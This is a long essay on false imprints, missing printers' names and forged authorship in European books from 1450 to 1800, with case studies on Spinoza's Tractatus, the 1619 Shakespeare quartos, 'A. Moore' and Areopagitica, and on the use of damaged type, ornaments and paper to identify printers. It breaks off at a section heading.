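# False Imprints and Forged Authorship in Early Print, and What They Suggest About Digital Provenance

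## What an imprint was and why printers falsified it

An imprint is the statement on a book, usually at the foot of the title page, that gives the place of printing, the printer or seller, and the year. Printing with movable metal type began in Europe around 1450, and between then and 1800 many European books carried a false imprint, which misstated at least one of these details. Others carried no imprint, and some named an author who had not written them. Printers and booksellers did this to escape censors, to sell pirated copies, and sometimes to borrow the authority of a respected name.

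### How a book reached its buyer

Making a book involved several businesses. A printing house owned the presses and the type, the small metal letters that workmen set by hand into pages, inked, and pressed onto large sheets of paper. Folding a sheet twice gave a quarto book, and folding it a third time gave the smaller octavo. A bookseller usually paid for the printing, hired the printer, and sold the copies, and often owned the right to the text. In eighteenth-century London, a wholesaler called a trade publisher might also distribute books and pamphlets on behalf of others.

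An imprint could name the printer, the bookseller who owned the copyright and the distributor. David Foxon, a historian of the English book trade, gave the full form in a 1976 lecture, quoted in The Grub Street Project's *The Meaning of the Imprint*, as "printed by X, for Y, and sold by Z". Eighteenth-century London imprints rarely gave all three names. Many pamphlets had only "printed and sold by Z", which normally meant "printed at London, and sold by Z", so Z was usually not the printer. Z might not have owned the text, hired the printer or even known the author. Even an honest imprint might therefore tell a buyer only who sold the pamphlet.

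Other marks could appear beside the imprint or on the pages that followed. One was the licence, official permission to print a text, which an examiner gave after reading it. Rushworth's *The Star Chamber on printing, 1637*, a transcript of the English rules of that year, describes the procedure. The applicant submitted two manuscript copies, and the licenser certified on both that the book contained nothing contrary to the Christian faith or the state. An official registry kept one copy so that nobody could secretly change the text afterwards, and the printer had to print the licence and the licenser's name at the front of the book.

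A privilege was a commercial grant from a ruler or state that gave one person the sole right to print a work for some years and threatened penalties for anyone else who printed it. It protected the holder's investment, although some buyers may also have taken it as a sign of official approval. Counts cited in Hylkema's *‘Goet, Origineel, ende Autentijcq’* (2024) suggest that only about one Dutch book in a hundred had a privilege between 1572 and 1700. A printer's device was the emblem a printing house put on its books to identify them, much like a shop sign.

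### The laws that required names

A printer's name was useful to buyers, but the authorities could also use it to identify whom to arrest. In England, the requirement to print names began with religious books. Henry VIII's *Proclamation against Erroneous Books* (1530) forbade anyone to print a new book on Scripture in English until the bishop of the diocese had examined and approved it. The printer then had to put the examiner's name and his own on every copy.

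On 8 April 1546 the Council of Trent, the assembly at which the Catholic Church worked out its answer to Protestantism, complained that printers were issuing Bibles and commentaries without permission, often omitting or inventing the name of the press and, "what is worse", omitting the author's name. The council ordered that nobody print a book on sacred subjects without the author's name, or sell or own one that the local bishop had not examined and approved. The approval had to appear at the front. Anyone who owned or read an unapproved book and would not disclose its author counted as the author. The penalties were a fine and anathema, which is exclusion from the Church. Johnson-DeBaufre, in *Today in History*, reads the decree as outlawing missing and fictitious press names too, but although the bishops complained about both, no clause of the order requires a printer to name the press.

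In France, the Edict of Moulins of 1566 required people to submit texts to the Crown for approval before circulating them, as Ball explains in *Item of the month* for Durham University's library. The French book police could seize imports and destroy banned copies, and in severe cases the courts could sentence offenders to death.

The English government meanwhile tried to control the presses themselves. On 23 June 1586 the Star Chamber, a royal court with wide powers over public order, issued a decree, which Deazley (2008) describes in *Commentary on Star Chamber Decree 1586*. Everyone who kept a press had to register it with the Stationers' Company, the guild of the London book trade. Nobody could set up a press outside London, Oxford and Cambridge, and the Archbishop of Canterbury and the Bishop of London were to see each text before it was printed. The Company's wardens could seize an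 illegal press and have a smith break it up before they returned it. None of the articles that Deazley describes required a printer to put a name on a book.

The Star Chamber's next decree, of 11 July 1637, imposed that general duty. Every book, ballad, chart or picture now had to carry the names of its printer, its author and the person for whom it was printed. Anyone who left them off stood to lose the copies and the press, and could face prison or corporal punishment. A separate article forbade printers to forge the "Name, Title, Mark or Vinnet" of the Stationers' Company, or of anyone with the right to print a work. A vinnet, or vignette, was a small picture used to decorate title pages, so the ban covered devices as well as names.

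Parliament abolished the Star Chamber in 1641, but the *Licensing of the Press Act 1662* restored most of its rules on printing. Printers again had to put their own names on whatever they printed and could not use other people's names or marks, but they had to name the author only if the licenser asked. The Act was in force from 1662 to 1679 and again from 1685 to 1695, when the House of Commons refused to renew it. Deazley's *Commentary on the Licensing Act 1662* (2008) attributes the refusal more to annoyance with the Stationers' monopolies than to support for a free press, though the Commons also objected that the Act had "in no wise answered the end for which it was made".

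Presses then spread to the provincial towns, and Plomer (1922) found in *A Dictionary of the Printers and Booksellers* that imprints rarely named the printer. The meaning of a missing name therefore depends on the book's date. Omitting the printer's name was illegal in an English book of 1670 but customary in a London book of 1720.

### Missing, false and joking imprints

Leaving out an imprint, unlike falsifying one, involves no false statement. The German religious writer Sebastian Franck published his *Paradoxa* at Ulm some time after 1534, with no imprint on the title page. An earlier book had already forced him to leave Strasbourg, and he may have hoped that the omission would keep him on good terms with the officials of Ulm. Johnson-DeBaufre thinks his motive is hard to determine. If that was his plan, it failed, because the city expelled him in 1539.

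A false imprint was meant to be believed, perhaps by a customs officer or a customer, whereas a joking imprint named a place or a printer that no attentive reader could take seriously. Celio Secondo Curione's *Pasquillorum tomi duo* (1544), a collection of satires on monks, the Pope and the Emperor, gave its place of printing as "Eleutheropolis", or Freedom City. Ball mentions a book supposedly printed in the middle of the sea, at the house of Henry Herring. Some imprints fell between the two kinds. The best-known false name, Pierre Marteau ("Peter the Hammer") of Cologne, began as a plausible one and became a running joke. A joke could protect its maker as well as a lie could, since a magistrate could not arrest an invented printer.

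An imprint can give a false place, false names or a false date. The title page can also credit the text to someone who did not write it, which is forged attribution. Knowing which detail is false does not explain why it was falsified, since the same invented name could protect a printer of forbidden theology or one pirating a bestseller.

Fear of punishment is the easiest reason for lying to understand. Plomer describes the case of William Anderton, who ran a private press in London after the Revolution of 1688. Robert Stephens, the government's Messenger of the Press, had known Anderton for over two years as a printer of seditious pamphlets but could never find out where he worked. In May 1693 Stephens followed two journeymen printers to a house and found Anderton in a secret room with a press and type. The jury took a long time to persuade, but they convicted Anderton of high treason over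 two pamphlets, and he was sentenced to death.

Piracy is reprinting a work without the consent of whoever claims the right to it, and it need not involve deception. A counterfeit is a copy of an existing edition made to pass for the original. Hylkema describes both in the case of *Self-stryt*, a biblical poem by Jacob Cats for which the Middelburg bookseller Jan Pietersz van de Venne obtained a four-year privilege in 1620. One pirate reproduced the whole book on cheaper paper, including Van de Venne's name, the printer's name and the extract from the privilege. Another produced a smaller, cheaper version with a single picture and no mention of a privilege, which nobody comparing it with the original would have mistaken for it.

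Hylkema also noticed that whether pirates in the Dutch Republic signed their reprints depended on the law. Reprinting a book that had no privilege was bad manners but legal, and the pirate often put his name on it. In 1648 Joost Hartgers reprinted a sea captain's popular travel journal that another bookseller had published first, and the title page gave his name and the location of his shop, next to Amsterdam's town hall. When a book did have a privilege, pirates who sold cheap versions left their names off or invented one. This is good evidence that they hid their names to avoid penalties rather than from any general preference for anonymity.

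### One title page, line by line

The publisher of the *Tractatus theologico-politicus* ("theological-political treatise"), by the Dutch philosopher Benedictus de Spinoza, had strong reasons to hide. Spinoza treated the Bible as a set of texts that people had written and revised long after the events, explained miracles away, and argued for religious freedom. The book ends by praising the liberty of Amsterdam's citizens, but the University of Amsterdam's *Book studies students unravel the mystery of Spinoza's unknown printer* (2013) notes that it could not be published there safely. Adriaan Koerbagh, another radical freethinker, had died in an Amsterdam prison in 1669. The first edition of the *Tractatus* came out in late 1669 or early 1670, according to The Spinoza Web, an online catalogue built by Utrecht scholars.

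The title page begins with an accurate title and a long, equally accurate subtitle, which says that a state can allow the freedom to philosophise without harming piety or public peace, and cannot abolish it without harming both. The page omits the author's name without substituting a false one, which left a prosecutor with no writer to summon. Next comes a verse from the First Epistle of John about knowing that God dwells in us. Below it, where a printing house might have put its device, is a small woodcut of a floral yoke that does not identify any firm.

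The remaining lines are the imprint. "Hamburgi", at Hamburg, is false, because the book came from Amsterdam. Anyone who believed it would have looked for the culprit in a German city, beyond the reach of the Dutch courts.

"Apud Henricum Künraht" ("at Heinrich Künraht's") is also false. Hamburg had no publisher of that name, as De Filosoof's *Filosofiegeschiedenis in titelpagina's, aflevering 10*, a Dutch philosophy magazine article, points out. The real publisher was Jan Rieuwertsz, whose Amsterdam bookshop, the Book of Martyrs, was a meeting place for freethinkers. The name resembles that of Heinrich Khunrath, an earlier alchemist and physician whose most influential work first appeared in Hamburg in 1595, according to Encyclopedia of Renaissance Philosophy's *Khunrath, Heinrich* (2017). If Rieuwertsz meant this as an allusion, some learned buyers will have caught it.

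De Filosoof says the invented name served two purposes. It kept the publisher from having to answer for the contents, and because it was so obviously invented, it hinted to experienced buyers that the contents were dangerous, which made them curious. The first purpose is hard to doubt. The second remains a good guess, because it is inferred from what experienced buyers should have noticed, without testimony from any of them.

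The printer is not named anywhere on the page, even under a false name. "Apud" refers to the publisher, and Rieuwertsz sent his printing out to other firms. Scholars long credited the printing to Rieuwertsz himself or to Christoffel Cunradus, a printer whose surname happens to resemble Künraht. Only in 2013 did two Amsterdam researchers identify the printer as Israel de Paull, by comparing type, initials and ornaments. Jagersma and Dijkstra describe this method in *Uncovering Spinoza’s Printers by Means of Bibliographical Research* (2014).

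The last line gives the date, 1670 in Roman numerals, which on the first edition is correct or only weeks off. On later editions the date is often false, and other parts of the title page change too. The table lists the main versions that The Spinoza Web and De Filosoof describe.

| Version | Real date | Date on title page | Place and publisher on title page | Author and work on title page |
|---|---|---|---|---|
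| First quarto | 1669 or 1670 | 1670 | Hamburg, Künraht | *Tractatus*, no author |
| Second quarto, one title page | 1672 | 1672 | Hamburg, Künraht | *Tractatus*, no author |
| Second quarto, other title page | 1672, very probably | 1670 | Hamburg, Künraht | *Tractatus*, no author |
| Octavo, one title page | 1673 | 1673 | Leiden, Isaac Hercules | Daniel Heinsius, historical works |
| Octavo, another title page | 1673 | 1673 | Amsterdam, Jacobus Paulli | Francisco de Villacorta, surgical works |
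| Two later quartos | after 1676 | 1670 | Hamburg, Künrath | *Tractatus*, no author |

It is unclear why the second quarto has two dates. The printer reused type from the old title page, and the 1672 version has two extra numeral I's, set slightly too high, at the end of the old date. The Spinoza Web's *Tractatus Theologico-Politicus (Bamberger T.2)* suggests that the publisher may have gone back to 1670 to disguise a new printing, but offers this only as speculation. The motive is clearer for the quartos of the later 1670s. The University of Utah's *Book of the week* notes that the Synod of Dordrecht, a church assembly, condemned the book in 1673 and that an official ban followed a year later. After that, a new copy dated 1670 could pass for old stock. The dates still cause confusion, as in the University of Amsterdam's announcement of De Paull's identification, which quotes the imprint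 of the 1670 book with the year 1672.

The octavo is the boldest example. It has one text and five title pages, three of which falsely name an author: Heinsius, a dead Leiden classicist; Villacorta, a Spanish physician; and Franciscus Sylvius, a professor at Leiden. Forged attributions usually lend weight to a text, but the publisher used these respectable names to disguise it, since a volume of collected surgery was unlikely to interest a censor.

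The disguise was thin. De Filosoof lists what a scholar would have noticed on the Heinsius version: an odd abbreviation after the author's name, an unknown publisher, and a "second edition" of a collection whose first edition nobody had seen. Leiden's church council was complaining about the disguised copies in 1673, the year they appeared. The attribution to Rieuwertsz is uncertain here, since the Dutch national bibliography's entry, Short-Title Catalogue Netherlands' *Tractatus theologico-politicus*, puts a question mark after his name.

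In 1685 a book on natural law and moral duties came out at Lund, in Sweden, with the same main title as Spinoza's notorious *Tractatus theologico-politicus* but a different subtitle. Robert MacLean of Glasgow University Library suspects that its printer hoped Spinoza's title would sell copies, a scheme that De Filosoof considers rather desperate.

The false lines protected De Paull better than his publisher, Rieuwertsz. They did not stop officials from confiscating copies of the book from shops in several cities, and they did not clear Rieuwertsz of suspicion. The Amsterdam church council had already remarked in 1669 on the sort of people who came to his shop and the strange talk they held there. In 1677 the Catholic vicar Jan van Neercassel told a cardinal in Rome that Rieuwertsz habitually printed whatever godless things the local freethinkers dreamed up. But the authorities had no title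 page that proved it. Nobody connected De Paull with the book for more than three hundred years.

### The question for signed media

A photograph, video or sound recording can now carry something like an imprint, called a provenance record. It describes who or what made the file and how it has changed since, and a digital signature on the record lets software detect later tampering. Convincing fakes have meanwhile become easy to make, and the record is easily lost, since many websites discard it when someone uploads the file and a screenshot does not copy it. People will therefore come across some files with a valid record, many with none, and a few with a misleading one. Buyers of books spent three and a half centuries with a label that any printer could forge or leave off, and how they managed may help people decide what to conclude in each case.

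## The surviving books: how many imprints were false, and how type and paper identify the printer

Library catalogues show fairly well how often printers left their names off. *John Milton's Freedom of the Press Pamphlet Printers Found* (Johndrow, 2019), a Carnegie Mellon University announcement, reports that printers did so on about a quarter of the known books and pamphlets printed in Britain from 1473 to 1800. *Contrastive Attention Networks for Attribution of Early Modern Print* (Vogler, Goyal and colleagues, 2023) gives the same 25% for all known books and pamphlets up to the end of the eighteenth century. Both texts come from one research project on English printing, so the second figure probably describes Britain too.

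The share was higher in Spain and Portugal. Belzarena, Mowlavi and colleagues (2026) report in *Theatre Chapbooks At Scale* that 40,952 of the 78,524 volumes published there in the seventeenth century, or 52%, do not name the printer. They take this as evidence that many printers were evading the laws on publishing. That is likely, but the count doesn't show why the names were omitted. The British figure has a similar weakness, because it combines years when leaving off the name was a crime with years when it was normal.

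False imprints are much harder to count than missing ones. A cataloguer can see at a glance that a title page names no printer, but a false imprint looks like a true one until someone finds a reason to doubt it. Until then, the catalogue lists the book under the false place or name. Every total of false imprints is therefore a minimum, since it includes only the detected ones.

Mitch Fraas of the University of Pennsylvania counted European books with false North American imprints. His blog post *Don't Believe that Imprint* (Mapping Books, 2013) maps more than 150 French, German and Italian examples from before 1800. A later article on the website of the Antiquarian Booksellers' Association of America puts his count at 173, of which 136 had Philadelphia imprints and 19 had Boston imprints. More than fifty of the mapped books came from Paris, and the French ones became more common around the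 time of the American Revolution. A German book on the Quakers with a Boston imprint came from Heidelberg, and some Italian volumes of the 1760s with the imprint "Pittburgo" (Pittsburgh) came from Milan.

Fraas took these cases from existing reference works and did not test the books' type or paper. He left out Spain, Portugal and the Netherlands, and when a reader pointed him to the Dutch national catalogue, he soon found a "Mississippi" imprint there. The total is therefore too low, and some of the imprints it includes may not have been attempts to deceive. In some early cases "Philadelphie" probably meant an ideal city of brotherly love, and Fraas thinks French printers later used the name mainly because it suited a radical book.

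The known cases are not a fair sample either, because bibliographers are more likely to notice an odd imprint like "Pittburgo" than an ordinary London name. To estimate the share of false imprints, someone would have to draw books at random from a catalogue and check each imprint against physical evidence.

### Identifying a printer from the book itself

An investigator starts by collecting books from the right period that name their printers, then looks for signs of the same equipment in the unsigned book. The method works only if the imprints on the comparison books are true, so it is safest to begin with uncontroversial books.

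The typeface, or design of the letters, can narrow the search for the printer. For books printed before 1501, a scholar measures the height of twenty lines of text, notes the shape of the capital M or Qu, and looks both up in a reference work that lists about 6,000 types. Christlein, Weichselbaumer and colleagues (2020), in *Proof of Concept*, call this method reliable but slow. They trained a program to identify eight types. It identified 1,211 of 1,213 pages in four distinctive types, but Johann Schäffler of Ulm used two similar types in the 1490s, and the program mistook nearly all the pages in one for the other. No comparable reference work covers the later centuries, and typefaces from that period are also weaker evidence because printers bought type from the same manufacturers and traded it among themselves.

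Ornaments can be more specific evidence. Chaki, Baltaci and colleagues (2024), in *Historical Printed Ornaments*, explain that the decorations in older books were printed from unique wooden blocks, so a block that appears in both a signed and an unsigned book links the two to one owner. Wear, inking and paper change how a block prints, which can make it hard to recognise. The best program they tried sorted 167 images of 36 blocks with 76% accuracy.

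During the eighteenth century, printers moved from woodblocks to ornaments assembled from small pieces of cast metal, which they bought from suppliers' catalogues. Chaki and colleagues studied the books of Marc-Michel Rey, an Amsterdam bookseller who published many of the Enlightenment philosophers. They found 72 different metal pieces in 100 ornaments and traced 51 of the pieces to the catalogues of two suppliers. Any other customer could have bought the same pieces, so one matching piece is weak evidence of who printed a book. The supplier can still be a clue, since Rey's counterfeiters used a different catalogue, Fournier's.

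Damaged type gives the most distinctive evidence. If a workman dropped a piece of type or the press bent it, every later impression showed the same flaw. After printing a page, the workmen took the type apart and sorted it for reuse, so one bent G could turn up in book after book. Vogler and colleagues compare such a letter to a fingerprint. Ink can make the damage harder to identify, because too little can leave a gap that looks like a fracture, and too much can fill a real one.

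Investigators concentrate on capital letters, which show damage more clearly and occur less often. An average page of Milton's *Areopagitica* has 240 lower-case e's and 3.7 capital C's, according to the Pittsburgh Post-Gazette (2019). Comparing every C with those in a hundred other books is tedious, and doing the same for the e's by hand would be hopeless.

Paper helps mainly with the date. *Looking Beneath the Surface* (Depledge, 2025) describes how papermakers dipped a wire mould into pulp made from linen rags. The wires left lines in the sheet, and a copper design sewn to the mould left a watermark, both visible against the light. Each mould was handmade and unique. A mould lasted about a year, and a copper design about six months.

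Paper was expensive, so publishers bought it for a particular book and used it up quickly. If two books contain paper from the same mould, with the copper design in the same position, the same publisher almost certainly issued both within twelve months. Paper therefore points to the publisher, who paid for the book and was often not the printer. Depledge considers it most reliable when combined with other evidence, such as ornaments.

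A printer's numbering and layout habits can suggest where a book came from. Printers put a letter and a number at the foot of certain leaves so that the binder could gather the sheets in order. They differed in whether they used roman or arabic numerals, how many leaves they marked, and how they set page numbers. These habits could spread from one printing house to another. Scholars had assigned a group of unsigned Spanish plays to the printer Francisco de Lyra partly because of their page layout, but Paula Casariego, one of Belzarena's co-authors, then found the same layout in plays attributed to Nicolás Rodríguez de Ábrego.

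Waste sheets, the spoiled or surplus sheets left over from printing, can identify the publisher of an unsigned pamphlet. *Who was "A. Moore"?* (2024), a note in a bibliographical journal, draws on the catalogues of London trade sales in the Bodleian Library. These show that booksellers kept waste sheets of their own publications, and there is no evidence that they kept other people's. A bookseller who had waste sheets of an unsigned pamphlet therefore probably published it. Finding a few stray sheets from other publishers would weaken this argument.

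### The Shakespeare quartos of 1619

In 1619 the London bookseller Thomas Pavier published nine quartos of plays under Shakespeare's name, five of them with false dates. The title pages of *The Merchant of Venice* and *A Midsummer Night's Dream* were dated 1600, for example, and that of *King Lear* was dated 1608. One of the five, *Sir John Oldcastle*, also had a forged attribution, since other playwrights had written it.

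Bibliographers accepted the dates on the title pages until W. W. Greg published *On certain false dates in Shakespearian quartos* (1908). Greg found the same watermarks in plays dated up to nineteen years apart. One printer could not have been using the same odd lots of paper in 1600, 1608 and 1619, so the quartos must have been printed at about the same time. Two years later William Neidig compared photographs of the title pages and found that the printer had reused lines of type from one to the next without taking them apart. A printer would not have kept that type set for nineteen years.

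Hailey later studied the paper far more thoroughly in *A Catalog of Paperstocks in The Shakespearian Pavier Quartos (1619)*, examining nearly 200 copies and identifying 53 stocks of watermarked paper. The printer was evidently using up many small lots. This strengthens Greg's argument, because such a mixture would be unlikely to recur by chance in plays from different decades.

The paper the quartos are printed on links them to one another more firmly than to a particular year, a caution also found in Purdy (2019), a personal blog on the quartos. The year 1619 comes from the title pages, because a publisher might have had reasons to print an old date such as 1600 but had none to print a future one.

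The usual explanation for the old dates is that in May 1619 the Lord Chamberlain, the court official who oversaw Shakespeare's company, told the Stationers not to print the company's plays without its consent. New copies that looked like old stock would not have appeared to break the order. The false date of 1670 on quartos of Spinoza's *Tractatus* published after 1676 may have had a similar purpose.

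### "A. Moore, near St. Paul's"

Judging by imprints, A. Moore was among the busiest booksellers in eighteenth-century London. Rogers (2025), in *A. Moore (pseud.)*, reports that the names A. Moore and J. Moore appeared on almost 600 publications between 1713 and 1759, counting separate editions of the same text. More than 200 gave the address as "near St. Paul's", an area at the centre of the book trade and too vague a description to locate the shop.

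Moore did not exist. Various members of the trade used the name when they did not want to use their own. The literary scholar Evan Davis suggests that it began as "J. Moore", an altered form of the name of John Morphew, a real trade publisher. Most of the early J. Moore pamphlets were sequels to the popular *John Bull* satires, which Morphew had sold.

Some people in London knew at the time that Moore was invented. In a 1730 play by Henry Fielding, a bookseller explains that his trade has "Messieurs Moore near St. Paul's", just as lawyers have stock names for imaginary clients. But the 1932 volume of Plomer's dictionary of the book trade lists Moore as a pamphlet-seller active from 1722 to 1747, and historians generally believed he was real until the 1970s. Until then, any count of false imprints based on such reference works would have missed hundreds.

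Identifying the people behind the name "A. Moore" took physical evidence. In a 2016 article that Rogers summarises, Andrew Benjamin Bricker compared the ornaments in Moore pamphlets with those in books that named their printers. The most useful were headpieces, the decorations at the top of a first page, and factotums, decorative blocks with a hole for any initial letter. Bricker traced some pamphlets of the 1720s and 1730s to the printer Henry Woodfall and others to the printer Thomas Read. Waste sheets showed that the bookseller Thomas Warner had also published as A. Moore.

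Bricker raises the possibility that Read kept a separate set of ornaments for illicit work. If so, Read knew that ornaments could identify a printer and guarded against it. Matching ornaments to those in signed books would miss a printer who did this carefully, so the printers identified this way may be the more careless ones.

Databases still only partly account for false imprints. The *A. Moore* entry in the CERL Thesaurus, a reference file that libraries use for names in the old book trade, now describes the imprint as fictitious but still gives Moore an occupation and an address. The Grub Street Project's *Publications of A. Moore (pseud.)* includes a warning that the project compiles its lists from title pages and may repeat false attributions.

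### Who printed *Areopagitica*

John Milton's *Areopagitica*, a plea against the licensing of books, appeared in November 1644. The title page named Milton, but its imprint gave only London and the year. For 375 years nobody could prove who had printed it. Historians suspected Matthew Simmons, who had printed other works by Milton and was known to print forbidden books.

Christopher Warren, a literary scholar at Carnegie Mellon, worked on the problem with Pierce Williams, Shruti Rijhwani and Max G'Sell. They used Ocular, a program that reads old print and cuts out an image of each letter. *Freedom, They Printed*, an account from the Pittsburgh Supercomputing Center, which provided the computers, says that they compared the pamphlet and several other forbidden books with about 100 books whose printers were known. The software collected the letters, and people then judged which damaged ones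 matched.

They published the result in *Milton Studies* in 2020. Damaged letters in *Areopagitica* matched letters in Simmons's books, as historians had expected, but also letters in books printed by Thomas Paine, Simmons's former partner. Historians had thought the two men stopped working together before late 1644. The paper also identified Simmons and Paine as the printers of eight other books on civil liberties.

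Some of the letters also matched books printed by Gregory Dexter, which is harder to explain. The government had raided and closed his shop early in 1644, and he left soon afterwards for what is now Rhode Island. Simmons or Paine may have bought his type when the shop closed, but nobody has found a record of a sale. Johndrow names Simmons and Paine as the printers "with the possible involvement of Gregory Dexter". The evidence is strongest for Simmons, because there were already reasons unrelated to type to suspect him.

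### Matching letters by computer: the *Leviathan* counterfeit

Comparing letters by eye is the slowest part of this work. Vogler, Warren and colleagues built a program to suggest likely matches. It takes images of two printed copies of the same letter and subtracts an average, undamaged version of that letter from each, which leaves mostly damage, ink and noise. A neural network then compares the same spot on both copies and gives a low score when the flaws are alike.

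A network of this kind learns from examples, but few confirmed matches existed, so the researchers made their own. They paired images of undamaged letters from different books, bent or broke both letters in the same place, and varied the ink on each separately. Specialists in old books compared hundreds of these artificial letters with real ones and adjusted the process until the damage looked right.

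The Ornaments edition of Thomas Hobbes's *Leviathan* is a counterfeit that bibliographers named after the decoration on its title page. *Leviathan*, a work of political philosophy, was first published in 1651. The counterfeit carries the same date but was printed more than forty years later. In 2008 the historian Noel Malcolm attributed it to the London printer John Darby. Warren and colleagues disputed this in 2021. They matched damaged letters by hand and concluded that John Richardson printed the book in 1695 or 1696.

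When the neural network searched for the matches that people had already found, mixed with 1,000 other letters, its first five suggestions included 58% of those matches. A simple comparison of the two images, without any training, found 40%. On the easier *Areopagitica* set, where every letter had a true match and no other letters were mixed in, the simple comparison did slightly better, finding 43% to the neural network's 39%.

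The researchers then tried the program in conditions closer to real use. An expert chose 246 damaged letters from the counterfeit, and for each one the program picked the ten most similar from 518,891 letters in 138 books. The expert judged these suggestions without knowing which book or printer they came from.

| Printer of the comparison books | Confident matches | Doubtful matches |
|---|---|---|
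| John Richardson | 31 | 40 |
| Richardson and Holt | 0 | 2 |
| John Darby | 9 | 28 |
| John Redmayne | 0 | 0 |
| Robert Everingham | 1 | 9 |

These counts support Richardson. Everingham is a useful comparison because nobody suspected him and he mostly used different typefaces. The expert still found one confident match and nine doubtful ones in his books, so some matches, especially doubtful ones, clearly arise by chance. Darby's nine confident matches are harder to dismiss. They could be mistakes or type that passed between the two shops. The raw totals also favour any printer who had more books in the pool. The expert found no match for about two thirds of the 246 damaged letters.

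The wider project has since put the printed letters it collected online in the Catalog of Distinctive Type. Bender's *A Lab for the Humanities* describes how a researcher can search the catalog for a letter that matches one in an unsigned book. According to the project's website, Print & Probability, the catalog contains more than 20,000 letters from over 240 printers who worked in London between 1660 and 1700. Warren has also lectured on who printed the 1689 English translation of Spinoza's *Tractatus*, which raises the same problem as the Latin original.

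### How the running titles show a book's production

A different line of research examines how a printing house made a book. The printer locked the type for all the pages on one side of a sheet into a frame. After printing that side, workmen replaced the text for the next side but often kept the running titles, the lines at the top of each page that name the book or one of its parts. Small differences in the letters and spacing of these titles therefore show which sides were printed from the same frame.

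In *Clustering Running Titles to Understand the Printing of Early Modern Books*, Vogler, Goyal and colleagues (2024) measured these differences with a simple program. It adds up the ink in each narrow vertical strip of a running title and sorts the totals into five levels, which turns the title into a string of symbols. It then counts the changes needed to turn one string into another and groups the sheet sides whose titles need the fewest. This method beat a neural network on seven of the eight test books and tied on the other.

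The table compares the program's accuracy with the score from randomly shuffling the correct labels.

| Book | Sheet sides | Groups | Program | Shuffled labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *The Institution of Gentleman* (1660) | 10 | 2 | 100% | 47% |
| *King Lear* (1699) | 12 | 4 | 100% | 72% |
| *Moral Discourse of Power* (1690) | 24 | 2 | 100% | 52% |
| *The Mayor of Quinborough* (1661) | 18 | 6 | 94% | 47% |
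| *Wisdom of God* (1691) | 30 | 8 | 80% | 37% |
| *Leviathan*, the counterfeit | 94 | 20 | 76% | 19% |
| *Parthenissa* (1676) | 62 | 19 | 74% | 32% |
| *Paradise Lost* (1667) | 84 | 12 | 48% | 25% |

The 76% on *Leviathan*, where shuffling gets only 19%, is more impressive than the perfect scores, because a short book with few groups is easy to sort. The program clearly failed on *Paradise Lost*, even though the researchers used that book to adjust its settings. It also must be given the number of groups in advance, which a researcher opening an unstudied book does not know.

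In the *Leviathan* counterfeit, the program correctly found several places where the printer had interrupted the work and started again. It found only one of the two cancels, pages that the printer replaced after printing them. Cancels interest historians because a censor or an editor may have demanded the change. Running titles can show whether two presses worked on a book at once, which may rule out a very small shop, but they do not identify the printer.

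### How many matching letters are enough

Each matching letter makes an identification more likely, and the effect multiplies quickly. Suppose, for illustration, that any of twenty London printers was equally likely to have produced an unsigned pamphlet. The chance that printer A produced it is then 5%.

An investigator picks ten damaged letters in the pamphlet and searches A's signed books for a match to each. Suppose that each search has a 30% chance of success if A printed the pamphlet, which is close to the share of letters matched in the *Leviathan* test, and a 2% chance of finding a match by coincidence if somebody else printed it.

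A match is then 15 times as likely if A was the printer (30% versus 2%). A failed search counts slightly against A, because it would happen 70% of the time if A was the printer and 98% of the time otherwise, a ratio of about 0.71. The investigator multiplies the starting odds of 1 to 19 by 15 for every match and by 0.71 for every failure. With three matches and seven failures, the odds become about 17 to 1 in favour of A, a probability of about 94%.

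This calculation assumes that A's type never left A's shop. If another printer had bought or borrowed it, that printer's pamphlet would show the same damaged letters as A's own books, with just as many matches. Even if this happened in only 2% of the cases in which somebody else was the printer, the results would change a great deal.

| Matches out of ten | Chance that A was the printer, if type never moved | Chance that A was the printer, if type sometimes moved |
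|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4% | 4% |
| 2 | 45% | 38% |
| 3 | 94% | 70% |
| 4 | 99.7% | 72% |
| 6 | over 99.99% | 72% |

In the right-hand column the chance stops rising at about 72%, even with a hundred matching letters. Matching letters can show that A's type printed the pamphlet, but not who was using the type. If the same damaged letters appear in A's signed books from both before and after the pamphlet, the type probably stayed with A. Matching ornaments or paper would also help identify the printer. *Areopagitica*, for example, contains Dexter's letters, but the government had already closed his shop when it appeared.

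The example also treats each letter as independent evidence. This favors the method, because one poor photograph or one overconfident judge could produce several false matches.

### Spanish plays and shared type

Belzarena and colleagues designed their method with shared type in mind. They studied *sueltas*, short and cheaply printed quartos of single plays, which printers in seventeenth-century Spain often issued without a name. Damaged letters turn up only by accident, so the researchers compared whole typefaces. For each play, their program averages the images of each letter, separately for roman and italic type, and measures how much the averages differ from those of every other play.

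Two plays will look alike on some letters by chance, so the program calculates the smallest number of letters that must share a typeface for chance to plausibly explain the rest. In a simplified example with made-up numbers, the program can compare 40 letters, unrelated plays look alike on 5% of them (two on average), and the two plays being compared look alike on 20.

The researchers' main collection had 88 plays, which make 3,828 pairs, so a rare coincidence would have many chances to occur. They therefore reject any explanation that requires a coincidence rarer than about 1 in 380,000. If only ten letters shared a typeface, at least ten of the other 30 would have to look alike by chance. The odds of that are about 1 in 860,000, so ten is too few. If eleven shared a typeface, at least nine of the other 29 would have to look alike by chance. The odds of that are about 1 in 130,000, which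 is within the limit, so the program would report that the plays share at least eleven letters.

Earlier scholars had identified the printers of 14 of the 88 plays, so the program's scores could be checked against their findings. Given one pair of plays from the same printer and one pair from different printers, the program scores the same-printer pair higher 99.7% of the time for italic type and 98.9% for roman. These figures come from only five printers, and the researchers do not regard them as proof that the program can identify a printer. Some pairs from different printers scored high because Lyra shared typefaces with Pedro Gómez de Pastrana, and Simón Fajardo sometimes used Manuel de Sande's material.

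The program mainly helps experts decide where to look. Checking about 100 plays by hand would take some 5,000 detailed comparisons. The program linked one unsigned play to Fajardo, and the experts then found the same layout and the same damaged type in his other work. In a separate collection of 21 plays, it moved two from Lyra's group to Rodríguez de Ábrego's. The experts confirmed that the italics were the kind found in the second group, and a broken piece of title type gave them another reason to suggest Rodríguez de Ábrego as the printer.

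It also picked out two plays that resembled each other and no others in the collection. The experts found that the plays shared a page layout, ornaments and damaged type, so one printing house almost certainly produced both. The printing house is still unidentified, because nobody has matched either play to a signed book.

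## Records of censors, courts and the book trade

Investigators can use type and paper to identify the shop that printed a book, but this evidence rarely shows whom the printer hoped to deceive or whether anyone believed the title page. Interrogations, police files, guild registers and booksellers' letters sometimes do.

### Machiavelli "from Palermo"

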